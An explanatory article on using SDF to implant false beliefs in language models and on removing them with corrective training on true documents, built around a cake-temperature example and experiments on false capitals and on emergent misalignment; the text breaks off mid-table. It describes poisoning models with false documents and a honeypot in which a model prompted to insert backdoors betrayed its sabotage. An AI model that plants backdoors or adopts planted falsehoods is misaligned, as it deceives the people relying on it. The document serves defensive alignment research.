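# Removing an implanted false belief from a language model by training on true documents

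## How a false belief is trained into a model and what removing it means

A language model learns false statements the same way it learns true ones, from text that treats them as true. To implant a false belief deliberately, researchers have one language model write thousands of documents that take the false claim for granted, then train a second model on them. The second model usually then states the claim as fact and acts on it. In corrective training, researchers try to undo this by training the model further on documents that state or presuppose the truth. Little is known about how well this works. Few experiments have measured it directly, mostly on small models, and much of the other evidence is inferred from research on how models acquire false beliefs.

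A common example in this research is a false belief about baking cakes. Cake recipes usually call for an oven at about 350°F (177°C). Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, trained models to believe that the right temperature is 450°F (232°C), and Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran many more tests on the same claim. The full false belief also includes professional bakers using frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. Here, 350°F is the reference (true) answer and 450°F is the injected answer.

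Wang and colleagues say loosely that a model believes a fact when it is "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts". They leave open whether language models have beliefs in any deep sense. An implanted belief, in the loose sense, is a false claim that training has led a model to state and act on. An implanted model is one that has been trained on the false claim but not yet corrected.

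### Training, log probability and adapters

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which turn a stretch of text into a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training nudges the weights so that the token that really does come next in the training text becomes more probable. Fine-tuning is more of the same, applied to a finished model with a smaller, chosen body of text. In both cases training drives down the loss,

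$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which adds up the negative log probability of each token given the tokens before it. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. If a document reads "preheat the oven to 450°F", the loss falls when "450" becomes more probable at that spot, whatever would happen to the cake.

Log probabilities are also useful afterwards, for measurement. A direct probe is a question that asks for the affected fact itself, in this case the right oven temperature. The margin on that probe is

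$$m = \log p(\text{350°F}) - \log p(\text{450°F}).$$

Suppose an ordinary model gives 350°F a probability of 0.60 and 450°F a probability of 0.03. The margin is the natural log of their ratio, ln 20, or about 3.0. Enough training on the false claim pushes the margin below zero, and corrective training should raise it again. Comparing margins can distinguish two models that both give 350°F as their most likely answer, when one gives 450°F a probability of one in thirty and the other one in a million.

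SDF experiments often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns an addition to it, $W' = W + BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, and $r$ is called the rank. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has about 67 million entries, and a rank-64 adapter for it has about one million. Slocum and colleagues normally used rank 64. When they cut the rank to 1, a single pass over the documents implanted beliefs much less well, but ten passes restored strong performance. So a false belief can be implanted by training very few parameters, provided the training goes on long enough. The adapter is separate from the original weights, so anyone who still has it can remove it and recover the original model exactly. Corrective training matters when this is impossible, for instance because the false documents went into a main training run.

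### The document pipeline

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) starts from a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the false claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. The context keeps the synthetic documents from contradicting one another. For example, a one-sentence claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law doesn't specify whether the year would have a different length or some mechanism would preserve it, so documents written from that sentence alone would give different answers.

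Wang and colleagues' pipeline extracts a list of key facts from the universe context. For each fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, such as a textbook chapter or a news article, turns each type into specific ideas, and drafts several documents per idea. The model then criticises and rewrites every draft. Wang and colleagues first reported that this revision step made a large difference, but then found that, because of a bug, the drafting model had never received the universe context, so revision was fixing inconsistencies the bug had caused. With the bug fixed, revision helps modestly. Slocum and colleagues found that one round of revision strengthens the trained model's belief, while a second has no effect or slightly weakens it.

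Slocum and colleagues also varied the features of the documents. Agreement with the universe context and plain, direct statement of the claim mattered most. Realism mattered much less, and it made no real difference whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous, invented or absent. They also kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate it, down to a corpus of paraphrases of the universe context. More variety hardly changed answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved performance on questions several steps removed from the claim. A developer who tries to correct a false belief by training on one true sentence in many wordings might therefore correct the model's answers to direct questions and little else.

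Training on such documents alone makes the model bring up the implanted topic where it does not belong. For example, a model taught a false story about the drug Relyvrio may mention it when someone asks about careers in healthcare policy. To reduce this, Slocum and colleagues put the same short tag at the start of every document and leave the tag out of the loss, which is known as masking. The model then learns to produce text like the documents when the tag is present, which ordinary users never type, but it still learns the documents' content. They also mix in ordinary web pages, one for each synthetic document.

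The standard run implants one claim in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, by training it on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. The synthetic documents are about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total, and cost around 80 dollars per claim to write. Belief in the claim usually appears after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

The method has changed little since. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) kept the masked tag, the equal share of web text and the rank-64 adapter. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, cross eighteen document types with six registers, three lengths and four stances towards the fact, then edit the documents to delete hedges and any allusion to the truth. The content taught need not be false. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, use synthetic documents to teach models about the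 specification of their own intended behaviour. Corrective training is also SDF, but with a true universe context and a model that already holds the false belief.

### Plausible and implausible falsehoods

Some claims go in more easily than others, and Slocum and colleagues sort their 24 false facts into four classes.

| Class | Example | What the claim runs against |
|---|---|---|
| After knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
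| Before knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

The cake claim counts as egregious, as do the claims that arithmetic varies by location and that Western intelligence agencies made up the Berlin Wall. It belongs in this category, even though it only gets an oven setting wrong, because a model has read an enormous number of cake recipes that contradict it.

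The classes are rules of thumb. A better predictor is the probability that the untrained model assigns to the false version in a two-way choice between it and the true one. This probability, calculated from the model's log probabilities, accounts for close to 60 percent of the variance between facts on most of the belief measures. The model's plausibility rating in words is a much weaker predictor.

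The false beliefs that are hardest to implant might well be the easiest to remove. A model that has been taught the cake claim was still trained on all those recipes earlier, so true documents would reinforce what it had already learned. For an event after the knowledge cutoff, the model has no earlier knowledge to reinforce. This is a guess based on how beliefs are implanted, and Slocum and colleagues did not test removal.

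### How deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth, since a model that merely repeats "450°F" on request would be easy to produce and not very interesting. Belief depth has three parts. Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks and reasoning that only touch on it. Robustness is whether the model maintains the claim under scrutiny and challenge. Internal representation is whether the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading, resemble those for true claims. Researchers check this with truth probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those activations.

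Three kinds of prompt test how generally the model applies the false belief. A downstream task might ask for the control code of a smart oven. A question about causal implications might concern burn-safety rules in commercial bakeries, without mentioning any baking temperature. A Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from guessed quantities, might ask for a bakery's yearly maintenance budget, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run because heat affects how long they last. Another language model then judges whether each response fits the false belief or the truth better. The reported rates exclude responses for which the judge cannot tell.

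On these tests, the implanted models apply false facts from every class, though egregious claims show up less in the downstream tasks. The false inverse cube law of gravity affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets. A model taught about an invented psychological effect in financial trading recommended that students take neuroscience when it was asked about a finance curriculum. The beliefs also carried over to Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, though every training document was in English. Knowledge edits, which compute a change to selected weights to replace one stored fact with another, mostly failed to spread in this way.

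Prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged, also did well on generality when the prompt was persuasive enough. For each claim, a language model wrote 20 prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the reported results come from the most effective one. Generality is therefore not a sufficient test of belief, since a model told to pretend that cakes need 450°F will also write oven code that uses that temperature. Pretence and belief respond differently to pressure, so Slocum and colleagues tried to talk the models out of their claims.

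One test used a prompt that begins "You were just finetuned on something false" and instructs the model to answer from common sense and first principles. Belief fell only slightly in the SDF models and much more in the prompted models. In another test, a second language model argued against the claim over four turns, including by pointing out contradictions that follow from it. The SDF models mostly continued to affirm the claim and often defended it with details from the universe context. When asked to find what was false in a passage built on the implanted claim, they usually could not, unless the claim was egregious.

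Sutradhar and Roger ran a blunter test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The user objects first that reliable sources disagree, then that authoritative references state the opposite. The model counts as holding the belief only if it still asserts it after both objections. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) on a single fact held up better than their own method, which trains one model to accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt.

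Longer reasoning also had a negligible effect on belief. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims, including the cake claim, in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They asked it for up to 30 steps of critical thought and made it reason for up to 1,200 tokens, beyond which it only repeated itself. In one transcript, the model notes that 350°F is common advice but still settles on 450°F. Within a single chain of reasoning, models switched between the true and false claims in at most 10 percent of cases, and for the more plausible claims they usually switched from true to false.

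Implanted beliefs do not always hold, and models apply egregious ones inconsistently. The model taught the inverse cube law uses it to solve physics problems, but correctly calls it false when asked to criticise a text that asserts it. When shown full descriptions of the true and false worlds side by side, models with egregious implanted beliefs often pick the true one. Belief also dropped substantially when Slocum and colleagues placed a model in an agent setting where a web search returned the true account. But a search result containing the false account swayed the model without the implanted belief to a comparable degree, so the drop mostly reflected a general deference to documents in the prompt.

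Two caveats make implanted beliefs look less solid than the best scores suggest, though neither provides a way to remove them. *Believe It or Not* reports that belief stays flat or grows with model size from 1 to 72 billion parameters, but its models are now well behind the frontier, and it notes that reasoning training at the time gave models little incentive to question what they had learned. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that an SDF model can't be assumed to believe the inserted fact, because role-play or sensitivity to context could also explain its behaviour.

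Persuading the model in conversation does not remove the false belief, because a conversation does not change the weights. A user who convinces the model that 450°F is the wrong oven temperature has corrected only that chat, and the model will go back to 450°F in the next one. A lasting repair has to change the weights, either by training the model further or by altering them directly.

### Who would want a belief removed

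Researchers implant false beliefs mostly to test models for bad behaviour. For example, they might make a model believe it is not being evaluated and then observe what it does. Wang and colleagues built a honeypot, a trap that makes misbehaviour visible, by teaching a model that human reviewers always skip code that follows an "ignore" comment. When prompted to insert backdoors, the model sometimes wrote such comments, which revealed its sabotage.

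After an experiment like that, a researcher with a copy of the original weights can load them instead of removing the belief. Removal is worthwhile if the implanted model has since had other training that the researcher wants to keep. The false belief may not be the only damage to that model. Sutradhar and Roger found that SDF on a single fact weakens a model's ability to tell real entities from fictional ones such as Hogwarts, or from invented ones such as an "Ondari River". Training on true documents about cakes might not repair this damage.

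A developer may also discover, after training, that the data contained false documents. Deleting them and continuing training takes little effort, but it may not remove the false beliefs. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) tested this on small models that had learned false capital cities. The models kept the false capitals after further training on text that left out the affected countries (replay). Labeling the documents as false would not have solved the problem either. When Slocum and colleagues opened every training document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, the notice weakened belief only in egregious claims.

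The developer may have a second reason to remove the false belief. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on facts that contradict what it knows can make it misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions more broadly. The effect differed between data that instructed the model to give the false answer and data that described a coherent world in which that answer was true. The paper also remarks that a true update that contradicts prior knowledge looks just like a falsehood to the model. If so, corrective documents could pose some of the same risk to a model that has thoroughly absorbed the false claim, though the paper's experiments on realistic facts began with models that favoured the true version.

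### Four things "removed" could mean

In the weakest sense, a false belief is removed when the model gives the right answer again. Asked for the oven temperature, it says 350°F, and the margin is positive. Most people would check this, but a model can pass for the wrong reason. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) describes models with the planted belief that "at most 16" means strictly below 16, which were then corrected on cases where that belief gives a wrong count. The models learned to count further, and some went too far, listing 17 among the prices of at most 16. Of 840 reasoning samples in the corrective training, 29 percent began by restating the false definition but still reached the right number. Similarly, a model corrected on cakes might learn to avoid 450°F but recommend 400°F. The paper's correction used short problems with answer keys, however, and training on documents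 may have different effects.

A developer would normally also want to correct the inferences drawn from the false belief, so that the oven code, the safety advice and the maintenance budget return to what they would have been without it. A false claim could affect many other beliefs. For example, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* examines whether documents announcing a new planet also make a model more confident that astronomy textbooks will need an update. Any related belief that changed with the false claim has to change back, and it may not do so at the same rate as the model's answer about the claim itself. *Misinformation Without Triggers* found models that answered the factual question correctly and still made the wrong decision.

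Removal could also mean that no trace of the false belief is left inside the model. Any fine-tuning changes a model's internals, even training on true documents, so the fair baseline is a clean control that had the same training with true statements in place of the false ones, and then the same correction. Any remaining difference between the control and the corrected model is the residue. Residue matters to a researcher who wants to reuse a test model, even when all its answers are right, because it could affect the next experiment.

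In the strictest sense, a false belief is removed only if it is no easier to teach again than it was the first time. Suppose it took 5,000 documents to implant the cake claim originally, but only 1,000 after correction. The relearning savings are then 80 percent, and some of the old belief evidently survived, even if no probe could find it. Wang and colleagues note that many methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model, leave the knowledge in the weights, where a little more fine-tuning brings it back. They raise the same worry about SDF, since the truth about cakes may survive beneath the implanted claim. After corrective training, the false claim about the 450°F oven may likewise survive beneath the truth.

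## Writing the corrective documents

A corrective corpus for the cake belief could be a single sentence, "cakes bake at 350°F", reworded thousands of times, or a small library of recipes, oven manuals and safety notices, some of which mention 450°F in order to reject it. The evidence for choosing between them is mostly indirect. Slocum and colleagues tested many properties of synthetic documents, but they used the documents to implant false claims. We can only infer that the same properties help true documents displace a false belief. The closest experiment on correction deals with harmful medical advice, which is more a habit than a belief.

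### What makes a document teach its claim

To find out which flaws matter, Slocum and colleagues had a language model revise a poor corpus in several ways, each meant to fix a different kind of flaw. Being consistent and stating the claim directly mattered most.

The benefit of direct statement fits how training works. For the token that actually comes next, the push on the model's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If an implanted model gives "350" a probability of 0.03 after "preheat the oven to", that token gets a push of 0.97, while a token it already gives a probability of 0.98 gets 0.02. A 500-token article about a village fête that gives the oven temperature once contains one such token, and the other tokens train the model to predict prose about the fête.

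Consistency may be harder to achieve with true documents, because the correct baking temperature for cakes varies. Fruitcakes bake at a lower temperature, some cupcakes at a higher one, and recipes for fan ovens usually reduce the temperature by about 25°F. A drafting model given only "350°F" will mention these exceptions in various documents without explaining them. The true universe context should therefore include the exceptions and the reasons for them.

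Earlier research suggested that models learn to trust reliable-looking documents. Slocum and colleagues found no such effect for famous people and institutions, so a corrective document probably gains little from citing a famous cookery school. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, especially when the model had to compare detailed technical descriptions of the true and false worlds. That revision also made the documents more generic, so the vocabulary may not be the cause. Including some technical documents still seems wise, since the false corpus contains technical-sounding reasons for 450°F.

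Variety mainly helps with inference, so a corrective corpus needs many types of document. Slocum and colleagues also found that documents worked better than the same number of tokens of plain explanatory text. Repeating a smaller corpus can replace some of the variety, but only for plausible claims. For the egregious "ignore" comment claim, belief on open-ended questions was 80 percent after training on 40,000 distinct documents, but 50 percent after the same number of steps on 2,000. The truth about cakes is plausible to an ordinary model but may not be to one with the implanted belief, so it is unclear whether repetition could replace some of the variety here.

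### Documents or conversations

Corrective text can also be written as conversations between a user and an assistant. Developers usually train a model only on the assistant's side, but training this way taught false facts less well than documents did. When Slocum and colleagues trained on the user's side too, conversations worked as well as documents.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* offers some evidence in favour of conversations. Training on liberal or conservative conversations changed how models behaved on a separate task about gender bias. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed sentiment on directly related questions but not behaviour on downstream tasks. However, the conversations expressed preferences while the documents presented facts, and they covered different subjects, so the comparison doesn't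 isolate the effect of format. The documents in *Believe It or Not* did affect behaviour on downstream tasks.

Slocum and colleagues tried to implant a false belief using training conversations that each began with a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model. In it, they told the model that a set of facts was false and that it must pretend they were true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer expressed the belief at all. They suggest that the training had changed a role the model plays rather than its ordinary behaviour. A corrective conversation in which the user says "assume cakes bake at 350°F" could fail in the same way, because the model might learn to give the true temperature only when playing a role.

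### Covering the consequences

Changing one fact implies changes to others, which *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) named ripple effects. It found that prominent knowledge-editing methods often failed to produce them. *SUIT* (2025) tested three later methods on 100 single edits, and the best score for facts that follow logically from the edit was only 0.257 out of 1. Training on varied documents spreads a claim much better than these methods, which change selected weights directly, but the results are still a reason not to assume that correcting a false belief will also correct the beliefs that follow from it.

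The false cake documents also taught much more than a temperature. Besides the frozen butter and the vanilla, the full claim includes adding olive oil, vinegar and boiling water. One sample training conversation adds that 450°F gives a perfect dark crust and makes the cake rise evenly within 45 minutes. If the corrective documents restore only "350°F", the model could still have the belief that a good cake has a dark crust, which supports using a hotter oven.

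Corrective documents shouldn't simply negate this list. Some real chocolate cakes use boiling water, and some cakes use olive oil or vinegar. Documents that say bakers never use these ingredients would replace one false belief with several smaller ones.

If the corpus covers every consequence, none are left for testing whether the model can infer them. For example, if the corpus includes a document on bakery maintenance budgets, a model that answers correctly about those budgets may have learned the answer from that document instead of inferring it from the temperature. A developer who wants to measure inference has to keep some consequences out of the corpus for testing.

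### Stating the truth or denying the falsehood

The simplest corrective documents never mention 450°F, because even a sentence such as "cakes do not bake at 450°F" trains the model to produce "450" in a sentence about baking cakes. Slocum and colleagues' experiments with disclaimers suggest that this risk is real. Even a notice identifying the specific false parts of a document weakened belief only in egregious claims, as their general notice had. However, those documents asserted the falsehood at length below the disclaimer. A corrective document that mentioned the falsehood would do so once and reject it in the same sentence, which may well be safer.

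Leaving the falsehood out has a different weakness, because the model may keep both claims. The implanted claim is that professional bakers use 450°F, so the model could reconcile it with a thousand home recipes at 350°F by treating 350°F as the amateur temperature. The transcript in which a model noted that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F suggests that this could happen. Documents can address this without naming the falsehood if they include professional bakers who use 350°F.

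Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, argue for naming falsehoods. They train models on truthful data mixed with false claims, each paired with its correction. These pairs make up 5 to 10 percent of the training tokens. Across four families of open models, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by 12 points, and rejection of misinformation rose by 30 points. This is evidence that models can learn from labelled falsehoods, but the aim was to make models resist misinformation in general, and removing a deliberately trained belief may be harder. Le-Cascarino, in *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, reports the results of reversing an SDF belief separately for each framing style, but there seems to be no controlled comparison of corrective corpora with and without denials.

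A reasonable compromise is to let most documents take the truth for granted and have a small share mention the false claim next to the right answer. In those few documents, the developer could also leave the tokens "450°F" out of the loss, so that the model reads the number without learning to write it. The standard recipe masks its document tag in the same way, but masking is untested for denials.

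It is also better to state that cakes bake at 350°F the way cookbooks do, as something nobody would argue about. Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, and that asking a model about its surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted one. A corpus full of sentences like "contrary to popular belief, cakes bake at 350°F" would teach the model that the truth is unusual and that most people believe the falsehood.

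### Correcting harmful advice

The most careful comparison of corrective data comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misaligned on unrelated questions. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with the same number of ordinary chats. Epifano either kept all the bad examples, deleted a random quarter of them, or had another model replace that quarter with correct answers to the same questions. Epifano trained on each version of the data for the same number of steps, with three random seeds.

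A judge model rated answers to 56 open-ended questions. It rated 28.5 percent of the coherent answers as misaligned with the bad data untouched, 26.8 percent after deletion and 19.5 percent after correction. Deleting half of the bad examples gave 26.3 percent, while correcting half gave 14.1 percent. When only a tenth were deleted or corrected, the two methods differed by 3.6 points, which could have been chance.

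| Comparison | Difference in misaligned answers (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a quarter, against leaving it | −9.0 | −11.2 to −6.8 |
| Delete a quarter, against leaving it | −1.7 | −5.4 to +2.0 |
| Correct a quarter, against deleting it | −7.3 | −13.2 to −1.5 |
| Correct half, against deleting it | −12.3 | −14.5 to −10.0 |
| Correct a quarter, against deleting it (Gemma 4 12B) | −5.1 | −6.7 to −3.6 |
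| Correct a quarter, against deleting it (financial advice) | −14.9 | −26.4 to −3.4 |
| Repair with corrections, against repair with ordinary chat | −12.5 | −19.2 to −5.8 |
| Repair with corrections, against repair with correct answers to other medical questions | −0.1 | −1.5 to +1.3 |

Correction also improved the medical advice. On 200 questions kept out of training, the model trained after correcting a quarter of the examples scored 12.9 points out of 100 higher than the model trained after deleting them (interval 10.3 to 15.5).

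The replacements seem to have helped because of their content. Rewording a tenth of the bad answers while keeping their advice had no clear benefit (misalignment changed by +1.2 points, interval −1.0 to +3.3). Over six seeds, deleting a quarter of the bad answers and adding correct answers to new medical questions averaged 3.8 points better than deletion alone and 5.1 points worse than correcting the answers to the original questions. Telling the rewriting model to be especially careful and avoid harm in answers on unrelated subjects, such as bicycles and pets, made no meaningful difference (−0.85 points, interval −1.9 to +0.2).

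The last two rows of the table are closer to corrective training, because they start from a model that is already misaligned. Epifano trained it for another 107 steps on one of three sets of 1,712 examples. Misalignment fell from 28.5 percent to 2.4 percent with corrections of the original bad answers, 2.5 percent with correct answers to other medical questions, and 14.9 percent with ordinary chat. Even with the two medical sets, the quality of medical advice remained 10.5 and 12.8 points below the original model's 85.5. Epifano did not test whether the improvement would last through further training.

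*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found a similar pattern in three models. It paired each of twelve misaligning datasets with each of twelve aligned datasets. Misalignment was low after most kinds of repair, regardless of how they related to the original harm.

This part of the result probably does not carry over to facts. The habit of giving bad medical advice affects answers to thousands of questions, so a model can unlearn it from good answers to almost any of them. The cake belief is a single claim, and true documents about bread or gravity don't cover it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* supports this distinction. Its models kept their false beliefs about capitals after training on text about other countries, whereas training on ordinary chat roughly halved misalignment in Epifano's experiment.

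However, correcting false documents may well still work better than deleting only some of them. If a developer finds and deletes a quarter of 40,000 false documents before training, 30,000 remain, far more than the 2,000 to 10,000 at which belief usually appears. If the developer corrected that quarter instead, the model would also train on 10,000 documents that contradict the rest.

Epifano also cites a warning about the length of training answers from Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026). In *An Emergent Mirage*, they trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and it stayed aligned through another round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky training could misalign the model again. Epifano therefore kept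 the amount of text the model was trained to produce similar across the three repair sets, at about 116,000, 113,000 and 130,000 tokens. The ordinary chats also had long prompts, which the model only read, so the match was not complete.

Training on long documents could also skew the results of a test of the cake belief, because the model might start to write longer answers that mention both temperatures, and a judge might count these as correct.

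### A small corpus for the cake belief

A developer could begin with 2,000 corrective documents of about 500 tokens each, which would cost about four dollars at the price Slocum and colleagues paid. The true universe context would include the facts that most cakes bake at about 350°F in both professional and home kitchens, that recipes usually call for softened butter and a teaspoon or two of vanilla, and that a much hotter oven browns the outside before the middle is cooked.

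| Document type | What the document says | Consequence it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook chapter for apprentice bakers | Professionals bake most cakes at 350°F, and why | Professional practice; the supposed benefits of a dark crust |
| Recipe collection | Softened butter, a little vanilla, and boiling water only in the recipes that need it | The false ingredients and methods |
| Smart oven manual | The "cake" setting heats to 350°F | Device settings and code |
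| Bakery safety sheet | How to handle tins from a 350°F oven | Burn-safety advice |
| Bakery production schedule | Baguettes at 450°F, then cakes at 350°F once the oven has cooled | Planning oven use; where 450°F is right |
| Advice column | A reader's cake burned outside and stayed raw inside at 450°F, so the columnist recommends 350°F | Diagnosing failures; denying the falsehood |
| Conversation with an assistant | A user asks how to bake a birthday cake and gets a full answer | Direct questions |

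The production schedule is included to prevent overcorrection. If every document that mentions 450°F rejects it, the model might learn to avoid the number and give bad advice about bread. The advice column is the only document type that denies the falsehood, and it could make up 5 to 10 percent of the tokens, the share Raza and colleagues use. None of the documents mentions maintenance budgets, so a question about them can be used for testing.

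If the original false documents are still available, rewriting them is a good alternative to writing new ones from scratch. A language model could turn each one into a true document of the same type and a similar length, as Epifano's rewriting model did with medical answers. The corrective documents would then cover the same consequences as the false ones, including any the developer had not thought of. The developer would still have to remove the consequences reserved for testing and prepare ordinary text of matching length for the replay comparison.

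## How much corrective training it takes to restore the answer

SDF usually needs 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, to implant a belief. Slocum and colleagues found this range by training models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Training on 10,000 documents was enough to mostly implant the more plausible false claims, as measured both by open questions and by a choice between the true and false versions. Belief in egregious claims, such as the one about cakes, kept increasing up to 40,000 documents.

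Making a model merely prefer a false answer takes far less training text. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu trained small models on short statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", in a corpus that also contained 465 true statements about each capital. With 500 false statements per country, Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters preferred the false capital in 54.5 percent of direct comparisons. With 1,000, they preferred it every time. Those 1,000 statements total at most 20,000 tokens, and the models were trained on them three times, so each falsehood took at most 60,000 tokens. SDF needs many times more, partly because most of a 500-token document is about other things.

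Lighter training also achieves less. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught small Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a certain metal melts when cooled. They graded each answer strictly, by whether it was right, and leniently, by whether it at least stated the relevant fact. Models trained on one repeated sentence scored 26 to 28 points higher on the lenient grade, so they could often state the fact but not use it. With 24 varied examples per fact, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Corrective training probably works the same way, so a little training on "cakes bake at 350°F" could restore that answer, while restoring other answers that depend on it could take much more.

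### Why the truth should return cheaply

The correct recipes in the model's earlier training should make the truth about cakes easier to restore. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls the tendency of fine-tuned models to revert towards their pretrained behaviour "elasticity". This tendency grew with the volume of pretraining text, which ranged from 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens in the tests. However, the tests concerned things like the style of generated text, not facts.

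In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) studied the same tendency by training models in one direction and then the opposite one, for example on safe answers and then on unsafe ones. The models quickly returned to their starting behaviour, no matter how long the first round of training had lasted. If beliefs work the same way, a false belief about cake implanted with 40,000 documents should be about as easy to reverse as one implanted with 10,000.

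Huang and colleagues also derive a formula for the speed of the change. In the simplest case, the model predicts a single token, has only two possible answers, and trains on the very question that the test asks. Let $s$ be the probability of the true answer and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The formula then implies that one step on the truth changes the margin by

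$$\Delta m = \eta\,[\,1 + (1 - 2s)\,] = 2\eta\,(1 - s).$$

The 1 in the square brackets is the pull of the training text, which Huang and colleagues call the driving force. The term $1-2s$ is the rebound force, which comes from the model's current preferences. The rebound force helps the correction while the model favours the false answer ($s$ below one half) and opposes it once the model favours the true one. The margin moves at nearly full speed when $s = 0.01$ and at a hundredth of full speed when $s = 0.99$.

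Models also learn material faster if they have learned it before. Huang and colleagues trained models on some material, reversed the effect until the models' behaviour was close to the original, and then trained them on the same material again. The longer the first round of training had been, the faster the models relearned. A model with the implanted cake belief learned from correct recipes first, so it should relearn 350°F quickly.

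Epifano's repair of harmful medical advice fits this expectation, since 107 steps of corrective training removed most of the misalignment that 857 steps of training had caused. But training on good answers to other medical questions worked just as well in that repair, and this advantage isn't available when correcting a single false fact.

### What could make it expensive

If an event happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, the model did not learn the true account in its original training, and the corrective documents have to replace a false account it has already learned.

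Even for cakes, the best predictor of implantation, how probable the model finds a claim before training, suggests that restoring the truth could be as hard as implanting the falsehood was. If an ordinary model favours 350°F over 450°F by 20 to 1, the false answer has about 5 percent of their combined probability. If implanting reverses those odds, the true answer has about 5 percent instead. But Slocum and colleagues fitted the predictor to models without implanted beliefs, and it doesn't account for what a model learned earlier and no longer shows.

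More varied false documents may also make a belief harder to correct. Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to a deliberately wide range of styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safe behaviour faster. SDF corpora are varied by design, so a belief implanted with them may resist correction better than one implanted with a repeated sentence. All the direct evidence below on correcting facts comes from short, repetitive statements, so it may make correction look too easy.

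### Correcting false capitals

Tian and Rizoiu ran the most direct test of how much corrective training is needed. They started with three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, each trained on 1,000 false statements about each of 11 capitals, alongside the 465 true ones. They then continued training on either true statements about the same capitals or replay, here 120 geography statements that left out those countries. They gave the same two kinds of training to clean controls, whose added statements had all been true.

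Tian and Rizoiu tested the models by comparing the probabilities of the true and false capitals after five differently worded prompts per country. Before correction, the false capital was more probable in all 165 comparisons over the three runs. The true capital was more probable in all 165 after 512 updates on true statements, but in only 9 after 512 updates of replay.

Each update trained the model on four sequences of 256 tokens, so 512 updates come to 524,288 tokens. That equals about 1,050 SDF documents, or about 95 documents and just under 48,000 tokens for each of the 11 capitals. Each falsehood was taught with 60,000 tokens or fewer, so correcting it did not clearly take less training. But 512 updates was the earliest point at which Tian and Rizoiu tested the models, and the models may have returned to the true answers well before then. After four times as much training, about 2.1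 million tokens, the true capital was ahead in 163 of 165 comparisons.

Longer replay barely helped. After 2,048 updates, the true capital was ahead in only 14 comparisons. When the models had to complete a sentence themselves, replay made matters worse. Answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165, with an increase in all three runs. The replay text consisted of geography statements, which may have made the models more likely to complete a geography prompt with whatever capital they had learned.

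Two earlier experiments, each a single run, continued replay for even longer. After replay with four times as many tokens as the false training, Qwen2.5-1.5B still gave the false capital in 13 of 24 direct answers, and SmolLM2-1.7B, another small open model, did so in 12 of 24. Corrective training had removed these false answers by the first test.

Experiments on larger models provide better evidence that restoring the truth takes little training. Tian and Rizoiu trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, open models from Meta and Google, on 512,000 tokens in which each of 12 false capitals appeared 128 times. Both models then preferred all 12 false capitals. After 128,000 tokens of corrective training, a quarter as much, both models wrote 12 true sentences out of 12. When the same amount of fresh text on other subjects was used instead, Llama still gave 11 of the false capitals and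 Gemma all 12. In a related experiment, Gemma answered 48 out of 48 questions correctly after training on each true fact 32 times.

| Model | False or harmful training | Correction | Result of correction | Result of other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,000 statements per capital, read three times | 524,288 tokens on 11 capitals | Truth ahead in 165 of 165 comparisons | Truth ahead in 9 of 165 |
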